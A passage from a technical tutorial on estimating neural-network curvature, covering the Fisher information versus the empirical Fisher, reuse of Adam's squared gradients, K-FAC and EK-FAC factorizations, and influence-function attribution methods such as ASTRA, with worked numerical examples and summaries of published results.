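
There is no first-order term because the divergence is zero at $\delta=0$ and never negative. Its second derivative there is the average of $-\nabla^2\log p$ over the model's own labels. By the chain rule,

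$$-\nabla^2\log p=\nabla\log p\,\nabla\log p^{\top}-\frac{\nabla^2p}{p}$$

Averaging the last term over labels gives $\sum_y\nabla^2p$, the second derivative of the total probability. The total is always 1, so this term is zero and only the Fisher remains. (He and colleagues write the expansion without the factor of one half, which has no effect on a ranking.)

This result holds for any parameter values, not only at a minimum of the loss, and it doesn't use the dataset's labels. The Fisher therefore measures how much predictions change, whether they get better or worse. When a model answers a question wrongly with some confidence, a weight can score high because it supports the wrong answer.

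The link to the loss comes from the GGN. With softmax cross-entropy, let $\pi$ be the vector of predicted probabilities and $e_y$ the vector with a 1 at label $y$ and zeros elsewhere. The slope of the loss with respect to the scores is $\pi-e_y$, and averaging its outer product over the model's labels gives

$$\sum_y \pi_y(\pi-e_y)(\pi-e_y)^{\top}=\mathrm{diag}(\pi)-\pi\pi^{\top}$$

The right-hand side is also the Hessian of the loss with respect to the scores, the matrix $A_n$ in the GGN, and it is the same for every label. Multiplying by $J_n^\top$ on the left and $J_n$ on the right, then averaging over examples, gives both $F$ and the GGN, so the two are equal. Martens proves the same for a wider family of losses that includes squared error. The equality requires that the scores be the inputs to the softmax, because treating the softmax as part of the network gives a different GGN.

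The Fisher has two practical advantages over the Hessian. It can be computed from the gradients that ordinary back-propagation produces, without second derivatives. It also has no directions of negative curvature, because each gradient $g$ contributes $(g\cdot\delta)^2$ to $\delta^{\top}F\delta$. Martens adds that contributions from different examples can't cancel, so a subset of the data should give a steadier estimate of the GGN than of the Hessian.

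### All labels, sampled labels or the dataset's labels

For each input and each possible label, the exact calculation computes the gradient of the label's log-probability, squares every entry and multiplies by the label's probability. It then sums over labels and averages over inputs. This takes one backward pass per label, which is easy for an image classifier with ten labels but not for a language model that chooses among 100,000 tokens at every position.

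The code can avoid the loop by sampling one label from the model's predicted probabilities, computing its gradient and squaring it. In a language model, the input is still the original text, and only the target at each position is sampled from the model. The resulting estimate is noisy but correct on average.

The third calculation, the empirical Fisher, uses the dataset's labels. Like sampling, it takes a single backward pass, and many importance scores for language models use it. Despite the name, it isn't a sampled estimate of the Fisher, because the labels don't come from the model. He and colleagues define the empirical version and then call it "the Fisher", while statisticians use "empirical Fisher" for the matrix that machine-learning researchers call the Fisher. The safest way to tell which version the code computes is to check where it gets its labels.

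Some implementations estimate the Fisher information using the model's most likely label instead of sampling labels from its predictive distribution. Kunstner and colleagues warn that this can introduce a large bias. For squared error, the most likely output is the prediction itself, so every gradient is zero and the estimate is also zero.

### A binary example

Consider a model with two possible labels and one output score. It gives label 1 a probability of 0.9. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to the score is $1-0.9=0.1$ for label 1 and $-0.9$ for label 0. The exact Fisher value weights the two squares by the model's probabilities:

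$$0.9\times0.01+0.1\times0.81=0.09$$

The empirical value is 0.01 if the dataset's label is 1, a ninth of the Fisher value, and 0.81 if the label is 0, nine times the Fisher value. Multiplying any of these values by the squared derivative of the score with respect to a particular weight gives the value for that weight.

Now suppose the dataset contains many such inputs. If 90% of them carry label 1, as the model predicts, the empirical values average $0.9\times0.01+0.1\times0.81=0.09$, which equals the Fisher value. If the model instead assigns probability 0.9 to every given label, the empirical values are all 0.01, while the Fisher value is still 0.09. If that probability is 0.99, the Fisher value is 0.0099 and the empirical value is 0.0001, so the gap grows from a factor of 9 to a factor of 99. When the model gives both labels a probability of 0.5, both values are 0.25 whatever the label.

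Sampling also adds noise. A single draw returns 0.01 nine times out of ten and 0.81 otherwise, so its standard deviation is 0.24, well above the average of 0.09. Reducing the typical error to 10% of that average takes about 700 draws.

The empirical Fisher's error can change the order of the weights because it isn't uniform. Suppose one weight affects only examples where the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and the score's derivative with respect to that weight is 2. Another affects only examples where the probability is 0.6, and its derivative is 1. Their Fisher values are 0.36 and 0.24, but their empirical values are 0.04 and 0.16. The order reverses because the empirical version shrinks the values more for weights whose examples the model handles confidently. Those may be the weights researchers need to find when they study a well-learned skill or memorized text.

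The true Fisher also falls as predictions become more certain, but more slowly. *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (2026) measures this as a language model learns from its own outputs. Over 250 steps, the average Fisher value per token fell from 22.2 to 11.6 millionths, while a reference value that treats all possible next tokens as equally likely rose from 141 to 184 millionths. The fall therefore came from how the model distributed probability across tokens, so a low Fisher value doesn't by itself mean that a weight has little effect.

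### The objection to the empirical Fisher

Kunstner and colleagues object that the empirical Fisher does not, in general, contain information about curvature. For a model with a single output $f$ and half the squared error as its loss, the two matrices are

$$F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_n\nabla f_n\nabla f_n^{\top},\qquad \tilde F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_n r_n^2\,\nabla f_n\nabla f_n^{\top}$$

where $r_n$ is the error on example $n$. As the errors shrink, $F$ approaches the Hessian while the empirical version $\tilde F$ approaches zero. Martens gives the smallest possible case, a model with one weight $\theta$ and loss $\frac{1}{2}\theta^2$. The curvature is 1 everywhere. The Fisher is also 1, but the empirical Fisher is $\theta^2$, which is 9 at $\theta=3$ and 0.01 at $\theta=0.1$.

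According to Kunstner and colleagues, the empirical Fisher matrix converges to the true Fisher matrix only if some setting of the weights reproduces the true probabilities of the labels and there is enough data, relative to the size of the model, for training to find that setting. Defenders of the empirical Fisher argue that the two matrices converge once the model fits the data well, but a large network that has fitted almost every training label fails the second condition, and simple models often fail the first. High accuracy doesn't show that the matrices agree. In Kunstner and colleagues' tests with logistic regression, the models whose assumptions were wrong classified at least 85% of examples correctly, compared with 73% for the model whose assumptions were right.

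A language model that has seen most of its training text only once, and is tested on similar text, probably comes closer to meeting these conditions than an image classifier trained until it makes no mistakes. This is probably no longer true once the language model has been fine-tuned for several passes over a small dataset.

The paper is mainly about optimization, where the matrix sets the size and direction of each training step. An error in the matrix's overall scale directly harms those steps but doesn't change a ranking of weights. Kunstner and colleagues concede that methods built on the empirical Fisher often work. They suggest this is because it measures how much gradients vary between examples, which helps an optimizer cope with noise. They would still use the true Fisher to measure curvature in virtually all cases. Estimating it with one sampled label per example takes no more computation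 than using the dataset's label, so its main practical drawback is sampling noise.

### Errors in code

The most common error is to square a batch's mean gradient instead of averaging the squared gradients of its examples. Suppose a weight's gradients on two examples are +1 and −1. Their squares average 1, but their mean is 0, and so is its square. More generally, if the gradients have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected results for a batch of $B$ examples are

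$$\text{average of the squares: }\mu^2+\sigma^2,\qquad \text{square of the average: }\mu^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{B}$$

If the mean gradient $\mu$ is zero for every weight, the error only divides all the scores by the batch size $B$. Otherwise it can change their order. With batches of 128, a weight whose gradient has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 should score 1 but gets 0.008. A weight whose gradient has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.2 should score 0.08 but gets 0.04, so it incorrectly ranks above the first.

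The error is easy to make because PyTorch normally returns only the combined gradient of a batch. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, found it in Avalanche and PyCIL, popular libraries for training networks on a sequence of tasks. The simplest remedy is to process one example at a time. *FisherEdit* (2026), a method for changing facts stored in a language model, does this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions and computes scores only for the matrices it will edit.

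When labels are sampled from the model's predictions, their gradients average zero for each input, so the cross terms between examples vanish on average. The cross terms remain if the dataset's labels are used instead. With sampled labels, multiplying the squared batch-mean gradient by the batch size $B$ gives an unbiased estimate of the Fisher diagonal, as Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fishers for Free?*. This estimate is noisier than an average of squared per-example gradients because each batch supplies only one squared number per weight.

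Scale factors cause mistakes that are harder to notice. Dangel and colleagues point out that PyTorch's squared-error loss leaves out the usual factor of one half, and that its averaging option divides by the number of outputs as well as the number of examples. Squaring a gradient squares any such factor. Averaging a language model's loss over the words of a passage also introduces a factor that gets squared, so if two passages have the same summed gradient but one is twice as long, the longer one counts a quarter as much.

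### Tests in continual learning

Van de Ven compared the calculations in elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to weights that earlier tasks depend on. The harder of his two benchmarks, Split CIFAR-10, divides ten kinds of image into five tasks of two kinds each, and a network learns the tasks one after another. The table gives the final accuracy in percent, with standard errors over 30 runs, at the best penalty strength for each calculation. The last column gives the time added to ordinary training.

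| Calculation | Accuracy | Extra seconds |
|---|---|---|
| All labels, all training images | 84.91 ± 0.65 | 345 |
| All labels, 500 images | 84.57 ± 0.72 | 41 |
| One sampled label per image | 83.77 ± 0.72 | 190 |
| Dataset's label (empirical Fisher) | 83.28 ± 0.77 | 190 |
| Dataset's labels, squared by batch of 128 | 83.38 ± 0.66 | 40 |
| No penalty | 69.53 ± 1.34 | 0 |

Every version of the Fisher calculation prevents most of the forgetting. Van de Ven describes the exact calculation as substantially better than the rest, but its lead over the empirical Fisher is only about 1.6 combined standard errors, which is suggestive at most. On the easier benchmark, built from handwritten digits, every version reached about 99%. The batched version needed a penalty orders of magnitude stronger than the exact one, so a penalty strength copied from a paper that computes the Fisher differently can be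 far too weak or too strong.

When computing time is short, he advises using fewer examples and keeping the calculation exact. The 500-image result supports this for tasks with two labels. For a language model, where every token in the vocabulary is a label, the equivalent is to sample labels.

### Reusing Adam's squared gradients

Adam, the most common optimizer for neural networks, already keeps a running average of squared gradients for every weight. At each training step it updates

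$$v\leftarrow\beta_2v+(1-\beta_2)\,\bar g^2$$

where $\bar g$ is the batch's mean gradient. Li and colleagues asked whether $v$ could replace the Fisher diagonal at no extra cost. It differs from the empirical Fisher in squaring batch means, and in including gradients from earlier versions of the weights. With the usual $\beta_2$ of 0.999, it averages over roughly the last 1,000 steps. (Li and colleagues give a figure of 10,000, which would require 0.9999.)

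They tried the substitution in six settings. The table shows accuracy or average benchmark score for five of them. The last column gives results for plain averaging for the two merging methods, a random choice of weights for the next two, and training without a penalty for continual learning.

| Use | Empirical Fisher | Adam's $v$ | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging eight T5 language models | 53.6 | 58.0 | 48.5 |
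| Merging RoBERTa text classifiers by another method | 93.99 | 94.00 | 93.88 |
| Deleting 75% of an image classifier's weights | 64.8 | 63.9 | 58.8 |
| Choosing which fine-tuned weights to keep in BERT | 82.4 | 82.3 | 73.2 |
| Continual learning on Split CIFAR-100 | 75.96 | 75.30 | 61.82 |

The sixth setting used the scores to predict which dataset was best to train on before a given task, with mixed results. For classification and regression tasks, Adam's values ranked the best dataset higher when the candidates were of the same kind (a mean reciprocal rank of 0.468 against 0.421, where 1 is perfect), but lower when they came from all 21 datasets (0.261 against 0.312).

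Loading the saved values took less than a second in every setting. Computing the empirical Fisher took about 8 hours for the T5 models, about 14 hours for the dataset predictions, and 2.5 seconds for the image classifier.

The better method depended partly on when training stopped. When Li and colleagues merged each T5 model at its most accurate checkpoint instead of its last, the empirical Fisher scored 59.0 and Adam's values 55.1, reversing the result in the table. Scale also mattered in continual learning. When $v$ was used with the penalty strength tuned for the Fisher, accuracy on Split CIFAR-100 fell to 61.53, about the same as with no penalty.

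These results show that several methods still work with a crude importance score, but not that Adam's values are close to the Fisher. The comparison is with the empirical Fisher, and a random choice of weights is an easy baseline to beat. Adam's values also describe the training data, so they can't provide separate scores for a target set and a reference set. Developers seldom release them with a model.

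Chen, Yang and Wu (2026), in *One Algorithm, Two Goals*, use the square root of $v$ as a curvature estimate when choosing which weights and examples to use for fine-tuning. Taking the root reduces a hundredfold difference to a tenfold one. It doesn't change a ranking by $v$ alone, but it does change a score that combines the estimate with gradients, as theirs does. Kunstner and colleagues note that taking the root, as Adam does in its updates, moves the estimate still further from the Fisher.

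### The diagonal depends on the coordinates

Two sets of weights can compute the same function but have different Fisher values. In a ReLU network, multiplying all of a unit's incoming weights, including its bias, by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged. But the Fisher value of each incoming weight falls by a factor of 100, and that of each outgoing weight rises by a factor of 100. Rescaling can therefore change how weights rank by Fisher value. Multiplying each Fisher value by the squared weight, as Optimal Brain Damage does with the Hessian, cancels this effect.

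That correction works for rescaling but not for rotation. Two consecutive linear layers allow a rotation because the second can undo a rotation of the first's outputs. If the old weights are $\theta=A\varphi$ for new coordinates $\varphi$, the Fisher becomes $A^{\top}FA$. This change of coordinates preserves the divergence between two sets of predictions but changes the diagonal entries.

Suppose the Fisher matrix of the earlier network with weights 1 and 2 equals its Hessian, with diagonal entries of 5 and off-diagonal entries of 4. The estimated loss increase from deleting both weights was 12.5 using the diagonal alone and 20.5 using the full matrix. If we change coordinates to the sum and difference of the weights, each divided by $\sqrt2$, the off-diagonal entries become zero and the diagonal alone gives 20.5. A diagonal estimate is therefore accurate only in coordinates where the interactions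 are small, and finding those coordinates requires the off-diagonal entries that the estimate leaves out.

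## Kronecker-factored estimates of each layer's curvature

A diagonal estimate is accurate only in coordinates where the weights barely interact. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) looks for such coordinates one layer at a time, using two matrices small enough to store. Martens and Grosse introduced it in 2015 to speed up training. Engineers now also use it to prune and merge models. A 2018 refinement, EK-FAC, has become a common way to trace a language model's outputs to its training data.

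### The gradient of a linear layer

A linear layer multiplies an input vector $a$ by a weight matrix $W$ to produce an output vector $s=Wa$. A bias can be included in $W$ by appending a constant 1 to $a$. Most of a language model's weights are in linear layers.

Let $\delta$ be the gradient of the log-probability with respect to $s$, for a label sampled from the model's own predictions. The weight $W_{ij}$ multiplies input $a_j$ and adds the result to output $s_i$, so its gradient is $\delta_i a_j$. The gradient for the whole matrix is the outer product $\delta a^{\top}$. LLaMA-7B has layers of 4,096 by 11,008 weights. In such a layer, the 15,104 entries of $\delta$ and $a$ combined determine all 45 million gradient entries for one example.

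The layer's block of the Fisher matrix has one entry for every pair of weights, the average product of their gradients. K-FAC splits that average in two:

$$F_{ij,kl}=\mathbb{E}[\delta_i\delta_k\,a_ja_l]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}[\delta_i\delta_k]\;\mathbb{E}[a_ja_l]=S_{ik}A_{jl}$$

The matrix $A=\mathbb{E}[aa^{\top}]$ holds the second moments of the layer's inputs, and $S=\mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^{\top}]$ holds those of the gradients at its outputs. The Kronecker factorization is exact if the inputs and the gradients are statistically independent.

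K-FAC estimates a single weight's curvature as $S_{ii}A_{jj}$, the mean squared gradient at the weight's output times its mean squared input. $S$ estimates how strongly the model's predictions depend on each output. Of these two factors, Wanda's score uses only $A_{jj}$. SparseGPT uses all of $A$ but in effect replaces $S$ with the identity matrix.

### Kronecker products and directions

The Kronecker product $A\otimes S$ is the matrix made by replacing each entry of $A$ with that entry times a copy of $S$. For a layer with two inputs and two outputs, suppose

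$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad S=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A\otimes S=\begin{pmatrix}6&0&3&0\\0&2&0&1\\3&0&6&0\\0&1&0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The rows and columns stand for $W_{11}$, $W_{21}$, $W_{12}$ and $W_{22}$, in that order. The 3 in the top row is the interaction between $W_{11}$ and $W_{12}$, which feed the same output. Weights that feed different outputs don't interact in this example because $S$ is diagonal.

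The eigenvectors of the large matrix come from those of the small ones. If $u$ is an eigenvector of $S$ with eigenvalue $\sigma$, and $v$ is an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $\alpha$, then $uv^{\top}$ is a direction in the weight matrix with curvature $\sigma\alpha$. Here $A$ has eigenvalues 3 and 1, along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, and $S$ has eigenvalues 3 and 1 along the two axes. The four curvatures are 9, 3, 3 and 1. The most and least sensitive directions are

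$$\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

Moving along the most sensitive direction raises both weights into the first output equally, while moving along the least sensitive direction raises one weight into the second output and lowers the other.

Each direction has a plain interpretation. Adding $\varepsilon uv^{\top}$ to $W$ changes the layer's output by $\varepsilon(v\cdot a)u$, so the layer now writes a little more of the pattern $u$ whenever its input contains the pattern $v$. The curvature is high if $v$ is common in the inputs and the predictions depend strongly on $u$. For any change $V$ to the weight matrix, the predicted effect is a sum over these directions:

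$$\frac12\sum_{i,j}\sigma_i\alpha_j\,(u_i^{\top}Vv_j)^2$$

### Storage and inversion

For the 4,096 by 11,008 layer, the savings are enormous:

| What is in memory | Numbers | Size at four bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | 45 million | 180 megabytes |
| The full Fisher block | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 8 petabytes |
| K-FAC's two factors | 138 million | 552 megabytes |

The factors still take up three times as much memory as the weights, mostly because one of them has 11,008 rows and columns.

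The block is also easy to invert. Dangel and colleagues list the rule $(A\otimes S)^{-1}=A^{-1}\otimes S^{-1}$, which holds if both factors have inverses. Multiplying a gradient matrix $V$ by the block's inverse then amounts to computing $S^{-1}VA^{-1}$. Inverting the full block directly takes on the order of $10^{23}$ operations, while inverting the two factors takes about $10^{12}$. This makes it practical to compute Optimal Brain Surgeon's adjusted deletion cost, which needs an inverse Hessian, for large layers, though the result includes K-FAC's errors.

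K-FAC code is easy to get wrong, and Dangel and colleagues admit that some of them had been unable to test their own implementations fully. One mistake is to confuse the two ways of flattening the weight matrix into a vector. Papers usually stack the columns, which gives $A\otimes S$, while code usually joins the rows, which gives $S\otimes A$. In a square layer, confusing them produces wrong curvatures without an error message.

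Cases in which K-FAC is exact make good tests. With only one example, $a$ is constant, so averaging over sampled labels affects only $\delta$ and the Kronecker factorization is exact. It is also exact for a network made entirely of linear layers and trained with squared error, because $\delta$ then doesn't depend on the input.

### When activations and gradients are related

A layer with one weight and two equally common examples is enough to break the independence assumption:

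| Activation and gradient on the two examples | True curvature | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 0.25 |
| (1, 1) and (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In both rows, the squared activation and the squared gradient each average 0.5, so K-FAC multiplies 0.5 by 0.5. In the top row, the weight has no effect on the predictions, because its input is zero whenever its output matters. In the bottom row, input and gradient are large together. K-FAC's error is the covariance of the two squares, with the sign reversed:

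$$\mathbb{E}[a^2]\,\mathbb{E}[\delta^2]-\mathbb{E}[a^2\delta^2]=-\mathrm{Cov}(a^2,\delta^2)$$

Hong and colleagues note that K-FAC can't represent input patterns that produce large activations and large gradients together. As a result, it can underestimate the curvature of specialized weights. Suppose a weight's input and gradient are both 1 on one token in a thousand, perhaps in passages about a rare subject, and both 0 elsewhere. The true curvature is 0.001, but K-FAC gives 0.000001, which is a thousand times too low. Real layers are rarely this extreme, since most outputs are used for many kinds of input and have some gradient on most tokens, but the bias is still a problem for studies of rare abilities.

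### Token positions

A transformer applies the same weight matrix at every token position, so the gradient for a passage is a sum over positions, $\sum_t\delta_ta_t^{\top}$. Multiplying this sum by itself produces terms that pair each position with every other, which can't be written as a single Kronecker product.

Dangel and colleagues provide two ways to handle repeated use of a weight, called "expand" and "reduce". Expand treats every position as a separate example, so the averages in $A$ and $S$ run over tokens. Reduce first averages the inputs and sums the gradients over the passage, then computes $A$ and $S$ from the results. Reduce suits models that combine all positions into a single prediction, such as some image classifiers. Expand is the natural choice for language models because they make a prediction at every position.

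Expand leaves out the terms that pair different positions. After the last attention step, these terms average to zero because each position's gradient comes only from its own prediction and the sampled labels are independent. Earlier in the network, attention carries information from one position to many later predictions, so the gradients at two positions can depend on the same sampled label. If a weight's gradient is 1 at both of two positions, the squared gradient for the passage is 4, but expand gives 2. If the gradients are 1 and −1, the true value is 0, but expand still gives 2.

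Another problem is that a few unusual tokens can determine the leading eigenvectors of $A$ if they contain the very large features that Wanda's input norms pick up. Since $A$ averages squares, a feature 100 times the typical size counts 10,000 times as much as a typical one on the tokens where it occurs.

### Damping

Many estimated curvatures are zero or close to it. For instance, if $A$ is 11,008 entries wide and is estimated from fewer than 11,008 tokens, some of its eigenvalues are exactly zero. Any method that inverts the curvature then divides by zero or by a tiny, noisy number.

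Damping adds a small constant $\lambda$ to every curvature before inverting. With $\lambda=0.0001$, the inverse barely changes for a direction of curvature 1, but for a direction of curvature 0.000001 it falls from 1,000,000 to about 9,900. The constant in SparseGPT's score has the same effect. Damping doesn't change a ranking of directions by curvature, because it adds the same amount to each, but it can change any score that uses the inverse. The right value of $\lambda$ also depends on the scale of the loss. If the loss doubles, every curvature doubles, so $\lambda$ has to double as well to have the same effect.

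Adding $\lambda$ to the whole block breaks its Kronecker structure, so some K-FAC programs add $\sqrt\lambda$ to each factor instead. The curvature along a direction is then $(\alpha+\sqrt\lambda)(\sigma+\sqrt\lambda)$ instead of $\alpha\sigma+\lambda$. If $\alpha=1$, $\sigma=0$ and $\lambda=0.0001$, this shortcut gives 0.0101 instead of 0.0001, which is about 100 times the intended damping. A program that already has the eigenvectors can avoid this by adding $\lambda$ to each product $\alpha\sigma$.

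### EK-FAC

EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions but measures the curvature along each of them again. It makes a second pass over the data, projects each gradient onto each direction $u_iv_j^{\top}$, and averages the squares:

$$\lambda_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\big[(u_i\cdot\delta)^2\,(v_j\cdot a)^2\big]$$

K-FAC multiplies the two separate averages, $\mathbb{E}[(u_i\cdot\delta)^2]\,\mathbb{E}[(v_j\cdot a)^2]$, so it repeats the one-weight error along every direction in the layer. EK-FAC removes that error and gives the correct values, 0 and 0.5, for the two one-weight layers above. It needs one extra number per direction, as many as the layer has weights, which brings the total for the 4,096 by 11,008 layer to 183 million.

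The directions themselves may still be wrong. Take a layer with two inputs, one output and two equally common examples. In one example the input is $(2,1)$ and the gradient is 1. In the other the input is $(2,-1)$ and the gradient is 0. The input second moments are

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

so K-FAC's directions are simply the two weights. The true block and the EK-FAC estimate are

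$$F=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad F_{\text{EK-FAC}}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

EK-FAC gives the correct curvature for each weight but misses the interaction between the weights. Raising the first weight by one unit and lowering the second by two has no effect on the example that matters, because $2\times1-1\times2=0$. The true curvature along that direction is therefore 0, but EK-FAC gives 0.8. Along the steepest direction, the true curvature is 2.5 and EK-FAC gives 1.7.

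EK-FAC is thus another diagonal approximation, in coordinates that usually suit the layer better than the individual weights. As Hong and colleagues point out, its values minimize the summed squared error over the block's entries for a given set of coordinates, so a diagonal approximation can reduce the error further only by using different coordinates.

### Influence functions as a test of curvature

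Researchers can't compare these estimates with the exact Hessian of a large model, so they often judge the estimates by using them to make predictions that can be checked by retraining. For example, an influence function uses curvature to predict how a model's behavior would change if it were retrained without one training example.

The derivation starts at a minimum $\theta^*$ of the average loss over $N$ examples, where the gradient is zero. Removing example $m$ leaves a slope of $-\frac1N\nabla L_m$, so the weights move by some $\Delta$ until the curvature of the loss balances it:

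$$H\Delta=\frac1N\nabla L_m\quad\Rightarrow\quad\Delta=\frac1NH^{-1}\nabla L_m$$

If $q$ is the quantity of interest, such as the loss on a test example, its predicted change is $\nabla q^{\top}\Delta$. The influence score is this prediction without the factor $1/N$:

$$\tau=\nabla q^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L_m$$

The influence formula uses the inverse of the curvature, so errors in low curvatures affect it most. If a direction has curvature 0.0001 and the estimate is 0.0002, the direction's contribution to the influence score is half what it should be. The same error hardly changes the predicted effect of deleting weights, because the direction adds almost nothing to the loss either way. An estimate can therefore do poorly on influence scores and still be good enough for choosing which weights to delete.

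### Where the error comes from

Hong and colleagues applied this test to the Hessian and four successive simplifications of it: the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN), the GGN without interactions between layers, EK-FAC and K-FAC. Their networks took 8 by 8 images of handwritten digits as input and had at most about 10,000 weights, so they could compute the exact Hessian.

The linear data-modelling score measures attribution quality. The experiment used 100 random halves of the training set, with 50 networks trained on each half from different random seeds. The sum of the influence scores of the examples in a half predicts that half's effect on a test image. The score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the measured results, averaged over test images. A score of 1 means that the predictions rank all 100 halves correctly for every test image.

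Their measure of curvature error asks whether the true Hessian $H$ undoes the estimated inverse. For training gradients $v_1,\dots,v_N$ and an estimate $\widehat H$, it is

$$\frac1N\sum_i\frac{\|H\widehat H^{-1}v_i-v_i\|^2}{\|v_i\|^2}$$

The measure penalizes low estimates far more than high ones. The error along a direction is $(10-1)^2=81$ if the estimated curvature is ten times too low, but only $(0.1-1)^2=0.81$ if it is ten times too high. K-FAC underestimates curvature when activations and gradients are large together, so it should score especially badly on this measure.

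In every setting, each simplification increased the error, and nearly all of them lowered the attribution score. The table shows the percentage of the total deterioration from Hessian to K-FAC that came from each simplification, for a network with 8 layers of 16 units.

| Step | Error, 10 epochs | Error, 100 epochs | Error, 1,000 epochs | Score loss, 10 epochs | Score loss, 100 epochs | Score loss, 1,000 epochs |
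|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to GGN | 3.5 | 2.6 | 0.04 | 71.6 | 19.4 | 5.2 |
| GGN to separate layers | 6.7 | 12.6 | 8.3 | 13.1 | 26.3 | 47.0 |
| Separate layers to EK-FAC | 29.6 | 26.8 | 50.7 | −2.3 | 30.4 | 8.7 |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60.2 | 58.1 | 41.0 | 17.6 | 24.0 | 39.2 |

(An epoch is one pass through the training data. The negative entry is a slight improvement.)

Hong and colleagues conclude that K-FAC's wrong curvature values cause most of the error. This is true at 10 and 100 epochs, but at 1,000 epochs the step to EK-FAC, which leaves each layer with imperfect directions, accounts for more of the error than the wrong values do. Its share grew only because other errors shrank faster. With more training, K-FAC's directions overlapped more with the true ones and the total error fell.

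An approximation step's share of the error is a poor guide to how much it harms attribution quality. Replacing the Hessian with the GGN caused under 4% of the error at 10 epochs but almost three quarters of the loss in attribution quality. At 1,000 epochs, when the network had mostly converged, the replacement had little effect. Dropping the interactions between layers then did the most harm, causing 47% of the loss in quality but only 8% of the error. K-FAC and EK-FAC both drop these interactions, so correcting the curvature values can't recover that part of the loss.

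There are theoretical reasons to expect blocks of weights to interact weakly, particularly in models with many possible labels, but Hong and colleagues note that these arguments only cover networks with at most one hidden layer. In their measurements, the interactions between layers grew strongly with depth and shrank only slightly during training. The GGN block for a pair of layers is large when changing either layer moves the outputs in similar ways, which seems likely for neighboring layers in a deep network. K-FAC's estimates of curvature directions and values also became less accurate with depth. Width made less difference. In networks with one layer of 32, 64 or 128 units, the two Kronecker steps together caused 71% to 79% of the error.

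The study is severely limited in scale and includes no transformer or convolutional network. The authors warn that even the ranking of the methods may not hold for larger models. They used no damping. Instead, they inverted only curvatures with magnitude above 0.0001 and ignored the remaining directions. They did not test other cutoffs.

### Correcting EK-FAC

In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy EK-FAC loses on larger networks. They used EK-FAC as the starting point for a more exact algorithm, ASTRA, which looks for the vector $x$ that solves $(G+\lambda I)x=v$, where $G$ is the GGN and $v$ is the gradient of the quantity of interest.

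An older method solves this equation by repeated small corrections:

$$x\leftarrow x-\alpha\big[(G+\lambda I)x-v\big]$$

Each step needs only the product of $G$ with a vector, which takes about as long to compute as a few gradients and includes all interactions between parameters, even across layers. But the iteration can converge slowly along directions of low curvature. Along a direction of curvature $\kappa$, each step multiplies the remaining error by $1-\alpha(\kappa+\lambda)$, and the step size $\alpha$ must stay below the inverse of the largest curvature. If the largest curvature is 100, a direction where $\kappa+\lambda$ is 0.01 needs about 23,000 steps to reduce the error to a tenth of its initial value.

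ASTRA multiplies each correction by the damped inverse of the EK-FAC estimate $P$:

$$x\leftarrow x-\alpha(P+\tilde\lambda I)^{-1}\big[(G+\lambda I)x-v\big]$$

If $P$ were exact and the two damping constants were equal, every direction would converge at the same rate. Errors in $P$ slow convergence but don't change the answer, because the corrections stop only when $(G+\lambda I)x=v$. Starting from zero with $\alpha=1$, the first step gives the ordinary EK-FAC result, so the changes made by later steps show the error in that result.

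ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps, while the older method can need thousands. It improved attribution scores in almost all of the settings Wang and colleagues tried, which included image classifiers, regression networks and GPT-2. In many settings it scored around 0.5, and averaging over several trained models often raised the score to 0.6. The largest gain was for ResNet-9, a convolutional image classifier, where EK-FAC scored 0.25 and the averaged version of ASTRA scored 0.6. Part of that gain comes from the averaging. ResNet-9 is also an unusually hard case for EK-FAC, which needs extra assumptions about how gradients vary across an image when it handles convolutional layers.

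Wang and colleagues also tested which directions matter by restricting the solution to those above various curvature levels on two image datasets. The scores fell when they left out the low-curvature directions. Stopping the older method early has much the same effect as leaving these directions out, because stopping after $J$ steps acts like additional damping of about $1/(\alpha J)$. With $\alpha=0.01$ and 1,000 steps, that damping is 0.1, which outweighs every curvature well below 0.1. The drop in scores also casts some doubt on the cutoff that Hong and colleagues used, since it may have removed directions where their better matrices could have helped.

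ASTRA's drawback for finding important weights is that it solves the equation for one vector at a time and doesn't produce a score for every weight or a better set of directions.

Heo, Rosser and Kim do change the directions in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026). They want to store a compressed gradient for every training example, because a full gradient for a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes. In each layer, they keep the EK-FAC directions with the highest curvature and divide each gradient coordinate by the square root of the damped curvature. They then compute the full matrix of interactions among the coordinates they kept and find its eigenvectors. For a model with 32 billion weights, this step reduces 262,144 EK-FAC directions per layer to 2,048 new ones, and storing the conversion takes about a gigabyte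 per layer.

At equal storage, the new directions beat a plain selection of EK-FAC directions on a language model with 7 billion weights. Retraining models of that size is impractical, so the comparison measures agreement with the influence rankings of uncorrected EK-FAC. Because EK-FAC is itself the standard of accuracy, the comparison shows that the new directions compress gradients better, but it doesn't show that they are closer to the true curvature. On GPT-2, which Heo and colleagues did retrain, EK-FAC predicted the results of retraining better than any other method they tested that scales to billions of weights.

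### Interactions between layers

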